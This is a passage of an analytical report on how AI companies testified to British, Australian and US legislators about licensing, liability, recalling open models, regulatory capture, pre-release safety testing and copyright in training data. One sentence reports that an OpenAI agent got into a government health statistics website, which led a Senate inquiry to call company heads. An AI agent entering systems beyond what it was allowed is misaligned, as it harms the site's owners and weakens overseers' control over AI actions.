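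Sherman questioned this, saying that Microsoft and Meta could cope with advance approval but that the extra work would shut out smaller companies. He wanted developers to assess their own models before release and document the results, with further duties for any model that crossed a threshold. Harding asked whether this would be like the audit of company accounts, where the government does not sign off the figures but everyone follows a clear standard. "Yes, that is exactly right," Sherman said.

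The comparison made Sherman's proposal sound stricter than it was. Large companies have to pay an outside auditor to check their accounts, whereas Sherman described a developer checking its own model and a regulator reviewing the work afterwards. That is weaker than the independent audits Altman had proposed in May. Sherman's point about small companies was reasonable, and Altman and Smith had also raised it. But he did not mention that licensing could be particularly awkward for Meta, since an agency that approves models in advance might refuse to let a developer publish the weights.

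The two companies' positions on open models were closer than one would expect from their business models. Larter supported open release for most models but thought it would probably be wrong for highly capable ones that somebody could use for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Sherman said Meta was "not dogmatic" and had withheld a voice generator because releasing it openly seemed a mistake. He also complained that nobody could agree on what a frontier model was, the same problem Ossoff had met in Washington.

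The Bishop of Leeds asked Sherman whether Meta was developing AI for its own benefit or for the good of society. Sherman said it could do both, and explained that people would use Meta's services more if they had better tools for making things to share. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can profit from a model that it gives away.

### Who should be liable

Harding then asked who should be liable when something goes wrong, given how many companies may have worked on a product. Sherman wanted everyone involved to share responsibility. The company that builds a model would be responsible for its training data and for telling customers what the model can and can't do. The company that puts the model into a product would be responsible for whether it suits that use, and users would be responsible for reckless use. Larter agreed and stressed that developers should be open about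 a model's limitations.

This is close to what Altman had told Durbin. It is hard to object to in principle, but it does not tell a court how to divide the damages. Microsoft argued in written evidence that developers would hardly be able to see many uses of their models and could not reduce the risks of those uses. Zoë Webster of BT, a telecoms company that buys models from others, had the opposite worry, that BT would be held accountable for faults in a model when the company had "no idea what data it was trained on" or how anyone had tested it.

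The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee set out both positions in its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It concluded that developers bear some responsibility, partly because customers know so little about the underlying model, but that nobody could say how far that responsibility extended in law. It recommended that the government ask the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to study the question. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, had suggested such a review. He told the committee that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless a customer made a mistake, such as poor maintenance.

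### Could a company recall an unsafe model?

During the discussion of open models, the Bishop of Leeds had quoted Ian Hogarth, who led the government's taskforce on advanced AI and then the AI Safety Institute, as saying that a closed system gives a government something closer to an "off switch". Sherman accepted that open models brought additional challenges and that developers had to be careful before releasing them.

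A few minutes later Stowell asked both witnesses whether a company could stop people from deploying a model that turned out to be unsafe after release, or recall it "like any product recall".

Sherman began by saying, "It depends on what the technology is and how it is being used." This was true, since a company gives up control of a model once it publishes the weights, but Sherman did not explain that. He said that the main thing was to consider such problems before release, then described Meta's guide to responsible use, extra training to fit a model to a particular purpose, output filters, and licence terms. Extra training and filters can make harm less likely, and breaking a licence may have legal consequences, but none of these measures would let Meta recall a model after releasing it.

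Stowell said she was conscious of time and asked to move on unless Larter had something "really exciting" and different to add, to which he replied, "Please."

PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* said in its headline that both men had dodged the question "almost entirely". That is unfair to Larter, because Stowell had practically invited him not to answer and, as the article notes, the session was pressed for time. It is a fair criticism of Sherman, because the question was simple and the answer for Meta's best-known models was no. He may have been reluctant to say so in public two weeks after a summit on AI safety, or may just have drifted into familiar material. Stowell could probably have got a plain answer by asking about Llama by name.

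A week later she got one from a competitor, Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind. Speaking about copyright, he said that once a company releases a model openly, "people can do whatever they want with that". In written evidence, Google DeepMind called the spread of capabilities through open models irreversible. This was correct, though it also served the company's interests because its own leading models were closed.

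Sherman's answer did not mislead the committee, which wrote that open models have no "undo" function if a serious safety problem emerges. The committee also found that British regulators had few ways to order a developer to recall a model or a website to take one down, and asked the government to create those powers. A take-down notice for an open model could at best stop new downloads.

### Google DeepMind, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI's absence

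OpenAI was due to appear with Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha on 21 November, but it sent nobody after its board dismissed Altman four days earlier. Stowell said the reasons for its absence were apparent to everyone, but that she expected OpenAI to keep its commitment to give evidence. The company then submitted written evidence, which became better known for its comments on copyright than for anything on safety. The *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that session shows that Stowell had planned to ask about OpenAI's reported threat to leave the EU.

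Ghahramani, a vice-president of research, was the most senior scientist any of the large companies sent to the inquiry. He said AI was too important to leave unregulated or to regulate badly. He wanted rules for each sector, so that people who understand transport safety, for example, would judge self-driving cars. He said existing laws already covered many harms, and he did not ask for licences.

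He was more specific about testing. He called it "incredibly valuable" to have an outside body such as the AI Safety Institute assess models, and hoped it would start work quickly. Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked whether anyone could have enough confidence in companies' own tests before release. He replied that testing had to continue after release, but did not say whether the earlier tests were good enough.

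He also argued that transparency has limits. Knowing all of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters would not be enough to tell how it affects users, because that depends on the finished product and its safeguards. McDermid, who was not selling a model, had made a similar point on 8 November. He did not want to look at two billion numbers from which he could learn nothing, and suggested that regulators work out which facts they needed, such as whether the training data resembled the situations in which people would use the model.

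Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, testified by video. He wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, as IBM had proposed in Washington. He said the EU's AI Act, then nearly finished, put heavy duties on the makers of general-purpose models regardless of how customers used them, even though an invented fact matters much less in a game than in a hospital. He feared that European companies would spend their energy on compliance and end up adding little more than cookie notices to American or Chinese technology.

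Andrulis gave the design of business processes as one example of a low-risk use. Harding pointed out that people have built a great deal of discrimination into such processes. Andrulis answered that he meant things like how a web shop ships an order, and that whoever runs a process is responsible for its results, with or without AI. He was more open than Ghahramani about the limits of his knowledge. When Fraser asked whether there were credible warning signs for the dangers of the next generation of models, Andrulis said that everybody agreed "we are not 100% sure that we have everything under control".

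### Regulatory capture

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses and reviewing more than 900 pages of written evidence. It concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing".

The peers worried less about corruption than about accidental capture, in which officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a small group of industry experts and come to share their assumptions. Their survey of ten regulators showed how easily this might happen. Although Ofcom, the communications regulator, had about 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, the medicines regulator had two data scientists and the equivalent of one and a half AI governance specialists. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased algorithms, had neither. The central team meant to support all the regulators had 23 people, and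 the regulators who appeared before the committee in November 2023 still didn't know how it would work.

Hogarth's appointment raised a related worry because he had invested heavily in companies connected with the policy he would lead. The government said it had arranged safeguards, including the sale of his personal holdings in companies that build large general-purpose models or safety tools for them. The committee questioned him in public and the department's top civil servant in private. It found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy, and praised him for accepting a financial loss to enter public service. But the government had set no deadline for confirming that the safeguards were complete, so the public could not check whether they were.

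The committee recommended several safeguards against dependence on industry:

- Officials should measure how new policies and standards affect competition.
- Departments and regulators should have people whose job is to attack a proposal before it becomes policy, and should seek criticism from outside.
- Officials should get more technical training.
- The government should publish proposed technical standards for consultation.
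- For senior AI appointments, it should describe how it is handling conflicts of interest and confirm within six months that it has finished.

These measures were cheap and sensible. They would help officials question industry's advice but would not make them much less dependent on it. The committee also wanted more people to join government on secondment from industry, universities and civil society. Secondments would bring in knowledge quickly, but they might also bring in some of the shared assumptions the committee was worried about.

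Warnings about capture can also serve a company's interests. One of the strongest came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, which told the committee not to let large AI businesses form "a government-protected cartel". The peers recognised these interests, and described a race between developers of open and closed models in which each side wanted rules that would benefit it. Their recommendation that the government should make market competition "an explicit policy objective" used Brooks's wording almost exactly, but they dropped his reference to open innovation and added that they did not mean to back open models at the expense of closed ones. The committee handled advice from a witness with a stake in the outcome well, because it kept the part that would help the public whichever companies won.

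### Too narrow a view of safety, but compulsory tests

The peers also thought the government had become too preoccupied with extreme risks. In April 2023 it had launched a taskforce both to build up British AI and to make it safe. By September the taskforce had a new name and was focusing on risk, and the government had disbanded two advisory boards with a broader outlook. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said ministers had gone into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute, a nonprofit, blamed big technology companies for the summit's narrow agenda.

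Hogarth defended dealing with the national security challenge before the opportunities, saying the challenge was urgent. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the government's work was still balanced even if its public statements had changed. The committee listed several programmes that supported her view but was not persuaded. It wanted more attention to economic opportunities and to immediate harms such as fraud, disinformation and bias. It also argued that Britain would not stay a leader in safety without a strong industry and universities, because people learn many of the necessary skills by building models.

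The committee considered a catastrophe that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain unlikely within three years, though it could not rule one out. The committee was almost certain that AI would not threaten humanity's existence in that time, and thought it highly likely that this would hold for a decade. It made these confident forecasts even though it had also found no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe. Russell, who had testified beside Amodei in July, told the Lords that he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to overcome the limitations that kept AI from being so dangerous.

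Even so, the committee asked for tougher rules on powerful models than the government was planning. It wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, with results reported to the government, and powers to suspend a release or order a recall. It called it "naïve" to think voluntary agreements would be enough in the long term. The crisis at OpenAI had helped to persuade it, because leaders who make promises to a government can lose their jobs overnight. Another reason was that Britain had no testing agreements with companies in China.

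The peers did not adopt Larter's licensing plan, and they opposed extensive new legislation aimed only at language models. Compulsory tests with a power to block a release would presumably still have needed an Act of Parliament, even if a short one. The peers also left the hardest details to the AI Safety Institute, including which models to test and what result would count as a failure. McLean had told them that AI had no tests comparable to even the first stage of a drug trial.

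### The government's reply and the Lords debate

According to UK Parliament, the government replied on 2 May 2024, a month after the usual deadline. Stowell wrote back the same day to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Computer Weekly reported that she thanked Donelan for engaging with the inquiry but said the government needed to go further in "significant areas". She said the government had done too little to protect competition and to guard against regulatory capture in important public bodies, and she criticised its position on copyright. Many of the committee's proposed safeguards applied to Donelan's own department, so the department had to decide whether it needed protection from the companies it worked with.

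Labour replaced the Conservatives in government at the July election, before the Lords debated the report. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) dates the debate to 21 November, more than nine months after the report's publication. Lord Kamall, a Conservative member of the committee, warned that big firms could use regulation to protect their profits. Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered for the Labour government, which had not written the policy being criticised. The motion was only to "take note" of the report.

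### The Commons inquiry and the AI Safety Institute's access to models

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had begun a broader inquiry into AI governance in 2022. Its *Oral evidence* (2023) for 22 February 2023 lists three company witnesses: Jen Gennai of Google, Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK and Adrian Joseph of BT. They appeared less than three months after ChatGPT came out. No company had yet promised the British government early access to its models, so members could not ask about that promise, which had become the most important one by the end of the inquiry.

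In June 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models for research and safety purposes. Governments and companies made further pledges on testing at the Bletchley summit in November. Britain's share of the testing was to be done by its new AI Safety Institute, which had a budget of £100 million over two years but no legal right to access models.

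In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not let the institute test their newest models before release. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate body in every country, and said Meta dealt mainly with the institute's American counterpart. Clark had a point, because outside testers need time with a nearly finished model and companies are often still changing it shortly before release. Clegg's objection was harder to reconcile with Meta's attendance at the Bletchley summit, since the company knew that Britain intended to run its own tests.

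The Commons committee, by then called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its final report on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for the election. It was concerned by reports that the institute had been unable to get access to some models, and recommended that the government name any developer that had refused and publish its reasons. The institute had no legal powers over the companies, and the prospect of being named would have given them a reason to cooperate without a new law. But the committee relied on press reports and did not itself establish who had refused, and the election ended its work before it could call the companies back to explain.

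The institute's access to models soon improved. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing the model in June 2024. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic was still letting it test models before release. Pre-release testing, which Clark had called very difficult, was therefore possible for at least some models. The companies still largely decided which models the institute could test and how long it had to test them.

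### The promised AI bill

Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, but did not list an AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate in 2025 to make the testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

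He did not do so. Ministers delayed the bill early in 2025, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration, and later discussed a wider bill that would also cover copyright. By the end of the year the government had introduced neither. A narrow law on testing would have been easier to pass, since the leading companies had already agreed to the principle and some were handing over their models. Adding copyright brought in a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries that the government had repeatedly failed to settle.

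## Company evidence on copyright and training data in Britain and Australia

The copyright dispute that helped to stall Britain's AI bill is mostly about money. If AI companies need permission to train models on books, songs and news articles, they may have to pay the owners of millions of works, who may otherwise get nothing. The companies' advice on copyright was more plainly connected to their costs than any other advice they gave legislators. But legislators also had more help in judging it, because the creative industries could send their own witnesses. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) reports that those industries contributed £124 billion to the British economy and 2.4 million jobs in 2023, compared with £11.8 billion and about 86,000 jobs for the AI sector in 2024.

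In May 2023, US senators asked Altman about paying musicians and news publishers, but committees in Britain and Australia examined the subject in much more detail.

### Whether training needs permission

In Britain, copying all or a substantial part of a protected work requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies. AI developers copy works when they collect them from websites, and usually again when they clean the text and convert it into a form a model can process. Training then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until they capture patterns in the data. The finished model consists of these parameters rather than a collection of texts, although it can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on.

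Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material, which normally involves copying it. British copyright law has an exception for this, but only for non-commercial research. A commercial exception would let a company copy any work it could lawfully access and train on it without asking or paying. The EU has such an exception, but owners can opt out. Japan and Singapore have broader ones. The United States has no specific exception, so its courts decide case by case whether a use is "fair". Training a model in a way that is lawful in one country may therefore infringe copyright in another.

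### OpenAI's "impossible" claim

After missing its session with the Lords in November 2023, OpenAI sent written evidence dated 5 December. The committee had asked about options for building models without copyrighted data. OpenAI (2024) answered that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code, so it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". The company wrote that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs.

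The claim was almost certainly right technically, because nearly everything written recently is under copyright, and a model trained on none of it would know little about the modern world. But it did not address the dispute, which was about the use of unlicensed material. In its submission, OpenAI listed data licensed from third parties as one of its three main sources and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press, but did not say whether a company could license enough data to train a leading model, or what that would cost. This was partly because the committee had asked about doing without copyrighted works, not about paying for them.

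OpenAI made its legal claim in half a sentence: "we believe that legally copyright law does not forbid training". It didn't say which country's law or which exception it was relying on, although it was writing to a British committee and copyright law differs between countries. Its technical claim that training requires copyrighted material doesn't support the legal one, because needing a material doesn't entitle a company to use it without paying.

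The Lords committee also received independent advice from Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University. She argued that the exceptions for temporary copies were narrow and did not cover large language models, according to Brunel University's *HoL Communications and Digital Committee*. In its February 2024 report, the committee left the legal question to the courts but criticised the firms' conduct. "The legalities of this are complex but the principles remain clear," it wrote, in a passage that the Copyright Agency's *UK Parliamentary report on Gen AI urges copyright compliance and licensing* (2024) quotes. The committee said some technology firms were making vast sums from material they had used without permission. The Publishers Association welcomed its advice that the government "cannot sit on its hands" and should settle the dispute, with legislation if necessary. The committee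 also wanted copyright owners to be able to check whether a company had used their work.

The government did not settle the issue, and that May the committee told ministers that their inaction amounted to endorsing the companies' practices, Computing reported in *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse*.

### Google and OpenAI decline to face the Commons

In December 2024 the new Labour government opened a consultation on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad exception for commercial data mining, or creating an exception with an opt-out and some transparency about training data. It preferred the last option.

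Two Commons committees held a joint session on the plan on 4 February 2025. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the successor to the Science and Technology Committee, said the committees had invited Google and OpenAI. Both companies replied that they could not take part in public while the consultation was open. The committees "chose not to press them", though Onwurah said it was very important for the public to understand how technology companies made these decisions.

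The companies' reason was weak, because the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, appeared that day even though it was probably still preparing its own response. Its deputy director, Vinous Ali, told the members that start-ups wanted the broad exception because an opt-out would rely on technical tools that were not yet ready.

OpenAI had just complained that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used its intellectual property to build a competing model. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, asked whether this was karma. There was no OpenAI witness to answer, so she put the question to James Smith, whose start-up ran a marketplace for licensed training data. He called it "a difficult point". He also said that AI companies had already taken in most of the internet and that "the original sin, if you like, has happened". Smith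 was well informed, but he had an interest in selling licences and could not speak for OpenAI.

Onwurah then wrote to both companies to ask how they had responded to the consultation (Mann, 2025, *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright*). OpenAI replied on 2 April. Tech Monitor reported that both companies opposed the government's plan. The creative industries also opposed it, for the opposite reason, so neither side wanted the government's compromise. The MPs learned the companies' positions from the letters, but could not interrupt with questions as they could at a hearing.

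### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

While the consultation was open, the House of Lords was debating a data bill, to which Baroness Kidron proposed amendments that would have made developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. More than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries signed a letter in support, while a group of AI founders, investors and academics called the amendments a serious threat to Britain's AI prospects. Ministers said they wanted real transparency but that a data bill was the wrong place for it.

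Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act without Kidron's amendments. The Act did not change copyright law, but as a compromise it required the government to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI by 19 March 2026.

The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Of those who used the online survey, 88 percent wanted licences in all cases, 3 percent wanted the government's preferred option and 0.5 percent wanted the broad exception. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and many copied template letters, but they show how well the creative industries had organised. Start-up founders and AI companies could not match them in numbers.

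### Plain questions from the Lords

The Lords committee opened a new inquiry in late 2025, under a Labour chair, Baroness Keeley. On 9 December it questioned three trade bodies, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The association's witness, Matthew Sinclair, said that people learn from what they read without owing anyone money, and that AI models do the same.

Viscount Colville of Culross, who works in television, asked whether developers were in fact making copies to create their databases. Sinclair agreed that "they are making copies", though not copies that shared the works with the world, and said this was why people saw a need for an exception. The Communications and Digital Committee had already heard several minutes of testimony about learning. This answer was much more useful for deciding how the law applies, because British copyright covers the act of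 copying, whatever the copier intends.

Sinclair's argument about practicality was better. Colville pointed out that television companies have to find and pay the owners of everything they broadcast, however complicated that is. Sinclair replied that nobody could do this for billions of web pages, and that the value of any single page to a model was effectively zero. Guy Gadney, who runs a small British AI studio, later gave some support to this. He said that publishers had once quoted his team £250,000 for ten 30-second music clips, and that a licence to adapt a novel into a video game had taken over a year. However, collecting societies already sell licences for many works at once, so a developer would not have to negotiate with every blogger.

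Keeley also pressed Sinclair on his claim, from a study his association had commissioned, that an exception was worth 20 to 40 percent of AI investment. She asked "20% to 40% of what?" three times before he gave a figure of £1 billion to £2 billion a year. According to the committee's report, what seems to be the same study estimated 2025 investment at $6.4 billion with an exception and $1.9 billion to $3.2 billion without one, a drop of at least half. Nobody reconciled these figures with Sinclair's. The study also left out any losses to the creative industries, so the peers could not tell from it whether Britain as a whole would gain.

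### Google's answers in January 2026

Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on copyright, appeared before the committee on 13 January 2026. Keeley thanked her for coming, since other platforms the committee had invited "did not feel able to do so". OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had given the inquiry written evidence.

Keeley asked whether creators should be paid when AI systems used their work. Carter talked about partnership and balance, but said Google did not believe it should license material on the open web. When Keeley told her that she wasn't really answering, Carter said, "If that content is freely available on the web, then no." Google would pay for access to archives and specialised datasets, and was already doing so. Under this position, most creators whose work Google had trained on would not be paid for it.

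Other factual questions were just as productive:

- Carter said that since 2023 websites had been able to stay in Google Search while keeping their content out of AI training. Keeley asked whether they could also opt out of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Carter said that this was under discussion with the competition regulator and that she couldn't give details.
- Colville asked how precisely Google could describe its training data. She said it could sort the data into broad categories, such as licensed or crawled content, but that listing every web address would be like summarising the internet. He contrasted this with Olmo 3, a model whose nonprofit developer, the Allen Institute, is open about its data.
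- Keeley asked whether Google told the UK AI Security Institute what was in its training data. Carter did not know and promised to check.

Carter also gave the Communications and Digital Committee an answer that was probably wrong. Baroness Wheatcroft said that models might still reproduce authors' work. Asked whether that possibility remained, Carter replied, "I do not think it does, actually." The committee's report cites research from the same month in which specialists extracted near-verbatim copies of entire books from some models. Carter had said that filters made copying rarer, which is compatible with this research but does not mean that copying is impossible. The committee also corrected her claim that Google's AI was not an information retrieval system. Several Google products, including Gemini, look up particular sources and summarise them.

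Keeley then asked why Google had announced £5 billion of investment in Britain. Carter called copyright "a top consideration", but Google had made the announcement without getting the exception it wanted. The announcement is only partial evidence against the warning that copyright law would drive investment away, because a British data centre can run models that Google has trained elsewhere.

### The British position in 2026

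In its report of 6 March 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the government to rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out and to legally require developers to disclose their training data. The peers rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning. They also argued that the companies would not be asking for an exception if they thought existing law clearly allowed them to train in Britain. This was a sensible inference, although a company can expect to win in court and still prefer to avoid a lawsuit.

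Twelve days later, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stated that its original plan, a broad exception with an opt-out, "is no longer the government's preferred way forward". But ministers did not choose another option. They said that evidence on how copyright affects AI investment was limited and uncertain, and that they would change the law only when confident of the result. On transparency, they proposed to develop best practice with industry, which falls well short of the legal duty that the Lords and Kidron had wanted.

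The creative industries had blocked the exception but had not won payment or disclosure. In an October 2026 letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when the government would consult on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, which it had promised to do that summer.

The courts had not decided whether training AI on copyrighted work without permission was legal in Britain either. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court rejected a remaining claim about the finished model in November 2025. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal a year later. Even a win would leave parts of the law unsettled, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s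 appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Most large models are trained abroad, so a British ruling on training might have little effect on the companies that make them.

### Meta and public posts in the Australian Senate

The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, with Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party as chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy chair. They questioned Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy policy director, on 11 September.

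Sheldon asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI. Claybaugh answered, "We have not done that," according to YourLifeChoices' *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user’s public data*. Shoebridge immediately challenged her, saying that unless people had deliberately made their posts private, Meta had taken every public photo and text they had shared on Facebook or Instagram since 2007. Claybaugh confirmed this. Her first answer may have come from a misunderstanding, but it would have left a false record if the committee had not followed up.

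She said Meta did not train on the accounts of people under 18. When Sheldon asked about public photos of his children on his account, she acknowledged that Meta would use them. Meta let users opt out in the EU, where privacy law is stricter, but not in Australia.

This was more a matter of privacy than of copyright, because Facebook's users license their posts to Meta when they accept its terms. Nobody who posted a holiday photo in 2007 could have been thinking of generative AI when choosing a privacy setting. "Public posts" accurately describes what Meta used, but it leaves out that the material goes back to 2007 and includes other people's children. The senators learned this by asking about specific years and specific photos. In London, Keeley and Colville also got their clearest answers by asking about particular things the company had done or would do, and by not accepting the first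 general reply.

The method works only if the witness answers. The committee complained that Amazon would not say how it used recordings from its Alexa voice assistant to train AI, and that Google would not say which of its users' data it had used. Firstpost's *Australia blasts Amazon, Google Meta for 'recklessly stealing data, creativity'* reported that the committee found Amazon, Google and Meta evasive. Meta eventually disclosed more than the other two but received the worst headlines, so companies may well conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

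### The Senate's recommendations and the exception

The committee's final report of November 2024 called the unlicensed use of creative work to train models an "unprecedented theft", according to the International Publishers Association. Its 13 recommendations included that the government require developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data and ensure that they license and pay for them. It also recommended a way to pay creators when AI systems generate material based on their work, and a law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk. In *Dissenting report*, opposition Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds agreed that policy should protect intellectual property but did not want it to hinder AI's economic opportunities.

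On 26 October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception. Her outright rejection went further than the position the British government took five months later. The Australian government's formal response to the Senate committee came on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the committee's report.

Anthropic continued to press the issue in July 2026, when it linked a planned $21.6 billion investment in Australia to certainty about copyright, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). Two days after the article appeared, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist has control, including over the price. "Anything less, is theft," he said, a line the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) later quoted back to him.

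*Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) reported from leaked documents that by September Albanese's government was considering ways to allow such training. One idea was to protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. Another was extended collective licensing, which lets a collecting society license works even for owners who have never joined it. News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups of copyright owners called the proposals an exception "in all but name". That is too sweeping, because creators would receive some money. They would, however, lose the control over use and price that Albanese had promised them. The government had published no draft law by early November.

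While OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for these changes, a separate, Greens-led Senate inquiry into AI and data centres asked Altman and Amodei to testify. The request came after an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics website, Stan (2026) reported on 26 September in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*. It is unclear whether either man appeared.

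## OpenAI and Microsoft against approval before release, US Senate, May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked it to create a licensing agency. Republicans now controlled both chambers of Congress, and President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Ted Cruz, who had blocked Hawley's AI liability bill in 2023, chaired the Commerce Committee. He invited Altman; Brad Smith of Microsoft; Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD; and Michael Intrator, head of CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips.

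In 2023 the Judiciary subcommittee had paired company witnesses with academics such as Marcus, Bengio and Hartzog. The Commerce Committee's panel had only chief executives and a company president. Smith pointed out that Microsoft worked with all three of the other companies, and none of the witnesses had much reason to challenge the others.

### Cruz's race with China

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Cruz said he wanted to beat China by out-innovating it, and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He expanded on this in his opening statement, which is reproduced in the printed record of the hearing, the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one was now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed the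 difference to technology and shale gas, and said only 6 percent of global funding for AI start-ups went to EU firms.

These figures are weak evidence about the effects of AI rules. The EU's AI Act only entered into force in August 2024, so it cannot have caused a gap that opened over three decades. Cruz was arguing from Europe's record with older technology rules and from the light regulation of the American internet in the 1990s.

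Cruz objected to far more than licences. He mocked government guidance documents as "something out of Orwell" and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Cruz now seemed to oppose even testing regimes that others would call light. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, had tried in the previous Congress to pass a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute was part of NIST, the federal measurement body, and tested models with the companies' consent.

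### Energy, chips and exports

In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and promoted Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres that he had announced with Trump in January. He proposed no regulation. At the hearing he said that the cost of AI would eventually converge to the cost of energy, and that he could think of no more important long-term investment for the country than energy.

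Smith said construction was slowed by the federal permit for building on wetlands, which took 18 to 24 months, while Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine. He also wanted more electricians, wider AI education and steady public funding for basic research. Su asked for more chip manufacturing in the United States and for immigration rules that would attract the best engineers. Intrator wanted faster approval of large power projects, and consistent rules so that a data centre would not be stuck in a state that restricted its use.

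All four witnesses wanted to sell widely abroad. The Biden administration had written a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and Trump was about to rescind it. Smith argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the race, since 78 percent of people live in neither China nor the United States. He still wanted to keep the rule's security standards for foreign data centres. Altman wanted some limits too, and said OpenAI would train its models in the United States.

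Much of this advice was sensible, and also what one would expect from companies that buy electricity and sell chips or computing. Altman also had a personal interest in fusion power. When Cantwell asked him in writing how the government could help scale it up, he replied that public support for research and pilot projects could be "crucial". He was then chairman of Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested $375 million. He had mentioned working on Helion in his opening remarks, but his written answer did not refer to his stake.

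### The question Altman answered with "disastrous"

Cruz criticized "standards" as a code word for regulation, then asked how harmful it would be to the AI race if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman gave his best-known answer in reply, "I think that would be disastrous."

Press accounts changed the wording of the question. Tech Policy Press reported that Altman had rejected proposals requiring developers to vet their own systems before release, but OpenAI was already doing that, and he defended the practice at the same hearing. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, came closer to the original wording with "requiring government approval before a model's release", but left out "heavy handed" and the comparison with Europe. The omission matters because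 few witnesses would defend a process the questioner had already called heavy-handed.

Cruz's question also relied on two doubtful examples. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, but not to get government approval before release. Cruz also said that SB 1047, a California bill, had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the state legislature passed it in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, but not to get a permit.

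Altman corrected neither example. He then said that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that American companies would fall behind if rules restricted any of these. He was especially worried about limits on training data. These were reasons to oppose some regulations, but they had little to do with approval before release.

Altman later gave a more relevant reason to Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. He said OpenAI staff joked about launching great new features that were "not available in the EU" because of the long process there before a model could be released. He said always being some months behind would be painful for users and would make it hard for a country to compete. A delay of months is a real drawback of any approval system. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so the delays Altman described presumably came from other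 laws, such as those on privacy.

### Standards from NIST

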